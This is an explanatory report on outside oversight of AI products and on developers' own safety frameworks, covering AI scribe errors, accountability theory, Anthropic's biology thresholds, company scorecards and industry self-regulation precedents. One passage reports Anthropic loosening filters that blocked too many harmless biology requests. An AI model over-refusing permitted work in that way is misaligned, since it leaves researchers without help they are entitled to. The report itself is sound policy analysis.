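# Outside Oversight of AI Products and the Safety Standards Developers Set for Themselves

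## Who can oversee an AI product, and what oversight requires

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) products means checking whether a product does what it should, and getting someone to act when it does not. Most of this work happens inside the companies that build the products. A developer writes and publishes safety rules, thresholds and claims about its own products (its declared standards), then mostly judges for itself whether it has met them. This is called self-regulation, whether companies do it alone or together. External oversight is scrutiny by people outside the developer who can obtain information, judge it and bring about consequences. Many outsiders can do one or two of these things, but far fewer can do all three.

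### Who might check a hospital's AI scribe

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the note for the patient's record, and often the letter to the patient as well. Hospitals and family doctors in England use 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes errors collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another swapped a prescribed drug for one with a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to stay on Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The errors were written in fluent, plausible prose, so a busy clinician could easily sign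 them off.

Several groups might have caught these errors. The maker knows the scribe best and can test it before selling it. The hospital can try the scribe before buying it and keep sampling notes afterwards. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, reports that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools for safety, performance, risks and possible bias. Either the maker or the hospital can hire an auditor to do an audit, a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a report. Doctors' associations can set terms for the places where their members work. For instance, the American College of Radiology will accredit radiology facilities on how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A patients' group can gather complaints. ECRI,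 a US patient-safety organisation, gathers reports from healthcare providers and has decided to include AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

A regulator can keep a product off the market if the law allows it, but this does not happen for scribes in England. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance in August 2026 but has not classified scribes as medical devices, so they avoid the safety and effectiveness tests that devices face before use. The United States has a similar gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled devices, but many tools with clinical uses fall outside its remit, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). Much hospital AI is therefore left to overseers with less power than a regulator.

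Oversight also depends on who is being checked. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) lists what a hospital has to demonstrate, including data management, bias reduction, monitoring and staff training. The program does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still use an AI scribe that drops the word "null". The certification might make hospitals more selective about the products they buy, but that is the only way it would affect the scribe's maker.

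Auditors conventionally sort assessments by the assessor's relationship to the company, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out three types. In a first-party audit, a company assesses its own products. In a second-party audit, the assessor is a party that has a contract with the company, or someone that party hires. In a third-party audit, the assessor is ostensibly independent. The maker's test of the scribe is first-party, the hospital's is second-party, and a regulator's would be third-party.

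An auditor whom the maker hires is hard to classify. Many people would call this a third-party audit, but Raji and colleagues note that the payment may stop it from counting as external oversight, a term they reserve for parties with no employment or contractual tie to the target. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) put outsiders whom the developer selects or pays in a separate category. It is safer to reserve "third-party" for independent outsiders and count a paid contractor as second-party, whatever the contractor calls itself. However, Raji and colleagues' definition would also exclude the hospital, because it has a contract with the maker. That seems too strict if the question is who can change a company's behaviour, since a customer who can cancel an order has more influence than most. It makes more sense to count customers as external overseers and then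 ask how independent they are.

### What it means to hold someone to account

People use "accountability" for almost anything good that an organisation might do. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) instead defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. For the scribe, the actor is the maker, and the forum might be a hospital, a regulator or a court.

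Under this definition, several practices don't count as accountability. Posting test results on a website is transparency, which is useful and perhaps essential, but no particular forum is questioning the maker. Asking patients what they want before designing the product is consultation, which comes before the conduct, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what the actor did. And if the maker's executives answer hard questions from a patients' group but face no possible consequences, they have explained themselves without being accountable.

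Some scholars reject that last exclusion and hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if they aren't imposed every time, separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He prefers the broader word "consequences", since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people. A consequence can be a fine, a veto or ruinous publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose it. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement, after which parliament presses the minister and the minister presses the agency.

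This indirect route is important for AI because most outside groups cannot impose sanctions themselves. Bovens was unsure whether interest groups and public panels amounted to full accountability mechanisms, since they often lack the means to judge and punish, and he left this as an empirical question. He was also writing about public authorities in Europe, which routinely answer to parliaments and courts. A private company's duty to explain itself has to come from a law, a contract or its own promise.

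Outsiders also run into what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody can tell who should answer for it. When an AI scribe gets a note wrong, the maker that built the scribe, the hospital that bought it, and the clinician who signed the note can each blame the other two.

### Being heard and having power

Bovens starts from the party that has to answer, while Sherry Arnstein started from the people affected by its decisions. She had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal program for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power each gives citizens over the result. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or "cure" them. In the next three (informing,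 consultation and placation), people can hear, speak and even sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share the decision or make it themselves only in the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Two of her cases show the difference. In New Haven, officials held a large public meeting about a grant proposal that residents had not helped write, and asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application unless they got time to rewrite it. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to pay their own organisers and planners, and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. The city council still made the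 final decision, as federal law required. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those 15, angry residents had pushed for it.

Patients are mostly on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients that they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care, which Arnstein would have called informing. Surveying patients would be consultation. Giving a patient a seat on the maker's advisory panel would be placation, unless the panel can stop something. An arrangement might count as partnership if the hospital needed the agreement of a patients' council before renewing its contract for the scribe.

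Arnstein meant her ladder to be provocative, and she drew it from cases she knew as an insider with strong views. It is good evidence that people can be heard without having power, but weak evidence that giving citizens more power produces better decisions. A board made up mostly of patients would not make a scribe safer if nobody on it could read the error data. Arnstein recognised this problem and wrote that partnership works best when leaders answer to an organised community and the group has money to pay those leaders and to hire (and fire) its own technicians and lawyers.

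### Four conditions

The closest thing to a published checklist for outside scrutiny of AI came in 2023. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, were concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and named six requirements under the acronym ASPIRE:

- Access to the model and to information about how the developer built it and how people use it.
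- A searching attitude, meaning that scrutinisers hunt for unknown faults as well as running standard tests. Volkswagen, they recall, designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
- Proportionality, so that riskier systems get more scrutiny.
- Independence, for which the developer has to give up some control over who the scrutinisers are, what they earn, what they examine and what happens to their results.
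- Resources, in time, money and computing power.
- Expertise, including specialist knowledge of fields such as biosecurity.

Read alongside Bovens and Arnstein, this list reduces to a few conditions. An overseer needs access to the information its question requires, a condition that all three works include in some form. It needs competence, which includes expertise, a searching attitude, and enough time and money to use them. Bovens's forum cannot judge what it does not understand, and Arnstein's residents needed their own technicians. An overseer also needs independence, so that the developer cannot steer the result. Bovens's definition does not require independence, since a boss can hold an employee to account without being independent of the firm, but an outsider whom the developer can replace or silence is a weak check. Proportionality is not one of the conditions because it concerns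 how much scrutiny a product deserves, not whether a given overseer can provide it.

The fourth condition is that a finding has consequences for the developer, such as a required fix, a fine, a lost sale or a blocked release. ASPIRE only touches on this, as "post-scrutiny actions" under the heading of independence, where the main concern is that a developer might stop scrutinisers from passing on their results. Consequence should be a separate condition because a checker can be free to publish everything and still change nothing. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that reliable information is "far from sufficient" for good governance.

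The scribe shows what goes wrong when access, one of the four, is missing. Healthwatch heard about errors that people had noticed. Its cases prove that scribes make serious mistakes but cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many patients received a wrong letter and didn't notice. Measuring the error rate requires comparing scribes' notes with what people said during the consultation. Sebastian Fox, Luke Markham, Ryan Lail and Michael Karotsieris did this in *One note in three* (2026), a test of three commercial scribes that yielded 618 findings (the number of distinct errors is a separate estimate). They used 142 consultations, many of them staged, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). In one, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the scribe's note recorded that the splint had been applied.

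Access does little good without the competence to use it. A patient could have both the recording and the letter and still not know that two similar names refer to different drugs. Healthwatch warned that errors may stay in the record if the patient does not catch them, which leaves the final check to someone poorly equipped to make it.

An audit can lack independence even when nobody lies, because the maker may choose what the auditor checks. Suppose the maker hires an auditor to check only whether the scribe transcribes speech accurately. The splint consultation could pass that audit, since the transcript would contain both the splint and the change of mind. The software made its mistake later, when it summarized the transcript, so the auditor's report would be accurate but miss the error.

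*One note in three* has little consequence for the makers of the scribes it scored. Fox and his colleagues call the products Scribe A, B and C, so a hospital manager who reads the study might well tell staff to check their notes more carefully, but cannot know whether to cancel the contract. As a result, no maker loses a sale over its own score. The regulator also has no approval to withhold as long as it does not treat scribes as medical devices.

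These conditions come in degrees, and they can conflict. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, use nearly the same ones: access, competence, independence and capacity (staff and money). They argue that the most independent auditors may be less efficient and less flexible than private ones. Their argument is about which auditors suit the task, since the study did not measure which regimes worked best. The conflict also appears in the hospital example, where the maker has the best access and probably the most technical skill, but the least reason to look for problems.

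### Experts, campaigners and the people affected

No outsider is likely to start with all four conditions, and different kinds of outsiders bring different ones. Domain experts bring knowledge. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to decide if an AI tool suits a particular medical use. It is probably right about that, but medical training alone doesn't tell these experts whether patients mind having software listen to them.

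The AMA also has members to protect, which gives it a stake in who pays when clinical AI harms a patient. Its AI principles, published by Imaging Technology News, commit it to advocating limits on physicians' liability. In late 2026 it issued a brief that divided responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, and argued that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). That may well be fair, but a patient whose doctor signed a wrong note without reading it could reasonably want the doctor to answer for it too.

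Civil society groups, such as charities and campaign organisations, can pursue an issue persistently and publicise it. The Patients Association, whose chief executive was among those raising concerns about scribes, can keep asking the same question for years and get it into the newspapers, but it cannot inspect the software. Such groups depend on attention and donations, which may lead them to focus on the most striking cases even when duller errors do more harm.

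Affected sectors and communities have experience of the product in use, and sometimes the power to refuse it. In healthcare, different people often hold that power and that experience. The hospital decides whether to buy an AI scribe, but the patient bears the consequences of its notes. The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, sent the FDA recommendations in October 2026 on possible rules for medical devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). A hospital wants accurate notes, but it also wants to save time and would rather not be the one sued. Raji and colleagues describe a wider separation in policing software, where the police are the customers and the people they police are not even users. A company's internal audits tend to focus on the concerns of customers and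 regulators, so they can miss the concerns of everyone else.

A group is not neutral or representative just because it is outside the company. Arnstein warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and she cited a government staff study which found that most Model Cities programs were not working with genuinely representative groups. The residents who took part spoke more for the upwardly mobile working class than for the unemployed, the young or the very poor. A patients' group might have the same problem, because it will hear most from people who are well enough to read their letters closely and confident enough to complain.

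These groups can contribute to oversight despite their mixed interests. A doctor can spot a wrong dose, a charity can keep public attention on the problem, and a hospital can cancel the contract. But the hospital has to receive the doctor's finding, including the product's name, and be willing to act on it.

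## The safety standards developers declare for themselves

Outsiders need a standard to judge an AI product against, and for frontier models, the developers wrote many of the standards themselves. Some are voluntary commitments, which are public pledges, often made to a government, that a company can break without legal penalty. Others are safety frameworks, which are longer policies in which a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

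The best-known pledges date from 2023, when the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

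At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. The frameworks' contents matter more now that laws in California and the European Union refer to them.

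### How a safety framework works

A framework is a developer's promise that if a model can do something dangerous, the developer will apply a matching safeguard. Carrying out that promise takes six decisions.

1. **Naming the danger.** Most companies watch two to four areas, such as hacking, biological weapons or loss of control over the model. Hardly any commit to looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.
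2. **Setting the threshold.** The developer says how much of the capability is too much. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Many companies use vaguer phrases, such as "meaningful uplift".
3. **Designing the test.** Nobody can check for a weapons capability by building the weapon, so the developer needs a stand-in, such as exam questions or a planning exercise.
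4. **Running the test.** The developer decides which version of the model to use and how hard to push it. A model that refuses dangerous requests may look less capable than it is, so testers often use a version without the refusals.
5. **Judging the result.** Somebody has to decide if the scores on the stand-in mean that the model has crossed the threshold.
6. **Choosing the safeguard.** The usual options are filters on what the model will answer, limits on who can use it, and security against theft. If none is good enough, a strict framework requires the company to stop developing or releasing the model until one is.

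A developer could hand any of these decisions to someone else. In practice it keeps most of them.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic released two models that autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and had to decide how dangerous each was in biology. It had already defined two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic can change these definitions, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous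 report.

The tests are easiest to follow in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that the company compared with Opus 5.5. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic chose the tests and ran most of its evaluations in-house, but several outside firms helped design the biology tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regarded anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic concluded that the model might be past CB-1 and treated it as if it were, as it had with earlier models.

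CB-2 was harder to judge. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran an exercise in which PhD biologists, working with experts in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Independent experts marked the plans and could not reliably tell which came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both took the results to mean that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

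That sounds fairly close to the definition of CB-2. Anthropic nonetheless decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short, because it seldom had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. This reading is defensible, since a crop defence is not a weapon, and biology experts who separately rated the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 meant help comparable to a world-leading expert's. But the results alone didn't settle the question. Anthropic had to weigh them, and it acknowledged "some uncertainty" about the answer.

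Three weeks later, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was also below CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company explained that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below that threshold. Outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR, had tested Opus 5.5 before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic then chose stricter safeguards than its own thresholds required. It gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology restrictions that it had already put on its Fable models. These restrictions also limit research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

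*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from another planning exercise, this one using Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, a further rise from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. As a safeguard, Anthropic released the model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable 5.2, which has strong biology filters, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

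Outsiders took part in designing, running and marking the tests, and Anthropic says their input contributes to its decisions. They were competent and had a good deal of access. But Anthropic alone set the thresholds, reached the verdicts and chose the safeguards, so the outsiders' role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

### How companies score

The biology case shows how much judgment it takes to apply one framework. Two 2025 studies compare companies, one by looking for evidence that the companies kept their pledges and the other by reading their frameworks.

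The pledges came from the White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average cannot be higher than 21%.)

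A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might have excellent security for its model weights and good reasons not to describe it publicly.

Some scores are also too generous. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% figure is therefore closer to the share of promises that a fairly lenient outsider could confirm at the end of 2024 than to the share that companies kept. It also doesn't show that the pledges changed anything,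 since a company could have done the same things without signing.

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether the company says how much risk it will accept and whether it has an internal auditor. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

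These scores are very low, but the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet, so it is more informative to compare the companies with each other. An imaginary company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting provisions that others already have.

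This is especially true of governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Even the imaginary company would score only 39% on analysing risk and deciding how much is acceptable, so the industry may not yet know what good practice looks like in that area.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a short policy. xAI had promised in its framework to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Nobody could have discovered from Anthropic's framework that the company ran without its bioweapon filters for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors,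 as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The ranking also deserves some caution because the scores depend on judgment and, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. Other rankings differ. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators that cover companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. The Index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference to Google DeepMind's looser wording, which lowers its score in their study because they assess only wording. A company that does a lot of safety research but promises little will do better on the Index than in their study.

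Some of the frameworks have changed since the researchers scored them. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the study, and both lost points on several criteria. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced its example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, with a reference to "historical rates". Either company's internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved, but neither gave a clear reason for the changes, so outsiders had no good way to tell.

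### What makes a framework hard to check

Vague wording is often the first obstacle for an outsider who suspects that a company has broken its framework. Companies tend to write that they "may consider" pausing, or will act "as appropriate", and a company that says only that it may pause doesn't break its framework by carrying on. xAI writes in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which lets xAI decide both whether the risks meet that description and what to do about them. There is a reasonable case for some of this flexibility, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. But that uncertainty is a better reason to stay flexible about which safeguard to use than about whether to use one at all.

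It is also hard to tell how much risk a company would accept. A usable risk tolerance has to cover both how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, so a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-hundred chance would both be compatible with the text.

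None of the twelve companies set a tolerance that combined severity with probability, or a measurable standard for its filters, such as the largest share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. In the biology case, Anthropic believes that its safeguards make the risk of catastrophe from known weapons "low, but still not negligible", but there too outsiders have no stated limit for judging whether that risk is acceptable.

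Frameworks can also leave it unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises on these decisions, but its leadership can decide without the group and is responsible for "accepting residual risks". Unusually, OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and named nobody with a clear right to overrule them. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". This is Bovens's problem of many hands inside a single company, because if a dangerous model is released, critics will not know whom to ask why nobody blocked it.

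Some promises depend on other companies' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. To check whether Meta has crossed it, an outsider would need to know what Meta's model and every comparable model can do. Outside evaluators might work some of this out, but none of the twelve companies promised to let them write up their findings without interference.

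### What declared standards are good for

Even a vague standard helps critics scrutinize a developer. Stelling and colleagues could show that "would" had become "may" because xAI had published both versions. Mowshowitz could ask what it would take to cross CB-2 because Anthropic had disclosed that CB-2 existed. Anthropic's own risk report revealed the missing bioweapon filters. Anthropic publishes such reports because its policy commits it to, so its declared standard helped expose a failure in the safeguards.

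As an awkward side effect, companies with detailed frameworks attract the most detailed criticism. The six Seoul signatories that had published no framework received no score, so they had no low score to explain.

Companies can also change their own standards quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85%, because its filters were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biologists with ordinary questions presumably benefited, and a regulator would probably have taken longer to fix the problem. But a company could also weaken a filter that was working well, and the change might look much the same to outsiders.

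Finally, a published commitment is evidence that a company was willing to make it. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to retesting its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. G42 commits to an external audit every year. A larger developer that calls such commitments impractical has to explain why these companies made them. The explanation may be that companies away from the frontier face less pressure to carry out ambitious promises, which Stelling and colleagues suggest makes it easier to publish them.

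## Why self-set standards hold or weaken

When a developer's own safety rules become expensive to follow, it can keep them or rewrite them. Both its managers' convictions and its competitors' behaviour affect that choice, but competitors' behaviour is easier to analyse from outside.

### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers know their systems best because they can study a model for months before anyone outside can use it, and they often notice a new ability before regulators hear of it. When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026, when it announced the third version, they could browse the web, operate computers and carry out long tasks alone (Anthropic, 2026). A law written for chat programs would not have covered most of the new risks.

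Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic put four successive versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and few legislatures could amend a statute that often. Companies can keep dangerous details private, such as those of a biology test that would show weapon-makers exactly where a model can help them. Companies lose customers when their products fail, so the maker of an AI scribe that invents diagnoses has a reason to fix it before a regulator gets involved.

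Self-regulation has achieved some things. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests about biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Those decisions probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, although outsiders know its reasons only from what the company has said.

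### The case against

A company can know about a danger and still be unwilling to pay to prevent it. If a safeguard delays a launch by two months, the company loses two months of sales, and a rival that skips the safeguard can make those sales instead. Customers can't reward the careful company if the two products look the same. Often the customers aren't the people most at risk, as when a hospital buys an AI scribe and its patients face most of the risk.

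*Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, presents arguments for and against self-regulation. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, wanted the government to encourage self-assessment. Three campaign groups (Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC) countered that self-regulation "will fail to forestall AI harms". Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, which suggests that it doubted promises alone would be enough, though it may also have expected to meet such a rule more easily than its rivals. The NTIA favoured combining internal and independent evaluation, partly because a company's internal assessment gives an independent evaluator something to verify.

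People inside the companies have made the competition argument too. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. He is one former employee, but a simple numerical example can show the incentive he describes.

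### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies sell similar models, and each would earn 10 if there were no safeguards and no accidents. A safeguard costs a company 3 in delays and lost features. A company that skips it while its rival keeps it takes 2 in sales from the rival. Each skipped safeguard also makes an accident more likely, which costs each company 2 on average, because the public tends to blame the whole industry.

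If both companies keep the safeguard, each earns 7. If only one keeps it, the company that skips it earns 10 (it gains 2 in sales and loses 2 to accidents) and the careful company earns 3. If both skip it, each earns 6. Each company therefore earns more by skipping, whatever the other does. It earns 10 rather than 7 if the other keeps the safeguard, and 6 rather than 3 if the other skips it. So both skip it and earn 6, although both would prefer 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A public promise to keep the safeguard makes no difference unless a company loses something by breaking it.

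| Situation | Both keep | One skips | Both skip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 7 each | Skipper 10, keeper 3 | 6 each | Both skip |
| Expected penalty of 4 for skipping | 7 each | Skipper 6, keeper 3 | 2 each | Both keep |
| Each skip costs both companies 6 in lost trust, not 2 | 7 each | Skipper 6, keeper −1 | −2 each | Both keep |
| Any skip brings regulation, at an expected cost of 4 to each company | 7 each | Skipper 6, keeper −1 | 2 each | Both keep or both skip |

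A penalty deters a company from skipping a safeguard if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the gain from skipping, which is 3 here. If outsiders catch one skipped safeguard in ten, the fine has to be more than 30, which is over three times what the company would earn without safeguards or accidents.

A shared reputation helps uphold standards less reliably. A company that skips safety work is deterred only by its own share of the damage to that reputation, which may be very small in an industry of a hundred companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. However, careful companies also suffer from a careless company's accidents, which gives them a reason to inspect one another.

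The threat of regulation works only while each company trusts the other to keep its safeguard. A company that skips its safeguard alone earns 6, less than the 7 it earns when both keep theirs. But once one company has skipped, regulation is probably coming anyway, so the other would lose more by keeping its safeguard.

Companies also compete more than once. A company that skips a safeguard gains 3 in the first round. If its rival notices and skips in every later round, the company loses 1 each time, which cancels the gain after three more rounds. This should restrain a patient company if its rival can see what it did. The figures are invented. Managers who care about safety for its own sake may keep a safeguard at a loss, though competition makes that more expensive.

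### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main US chemical trade association started Responsible Care, a program of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe. Protecting the industry's shared reputation was therefore a strong motive for creating the program. But members mostly reported their own progress, and in the program's first decade the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

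In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed more than 3,000 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. After the program began, its members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members did.

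This doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members pollute more, since they might have done even worse without it. But dirty plants usually have more easy improvements to make, so the slower progress is hard to excuse. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and in 2013 they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, possibly because an explosion damages the company's own property and gets into the news, while slightly higher emissions do neither.

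An industry representative replied in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new management system had replaced the program's old codes, and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the program improve.

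Two academics with no power over the chemical industry may have changed how it regulated itself. They could do their study because federal law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. Nobody could do a similar study of AI safety frameworks today, because developers don't have to report comparable figures on how often their safeguards fail.

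### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's engineers

US nuclear operators also began regulating themselves after a disaster, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) months after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, grade the plant from 1 to 5, and give the results to the industry's chief executives but not to the public. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

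INPO's president told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical nuclear plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO cannot claim all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period and there was no group of American plants without INPO for comparison.

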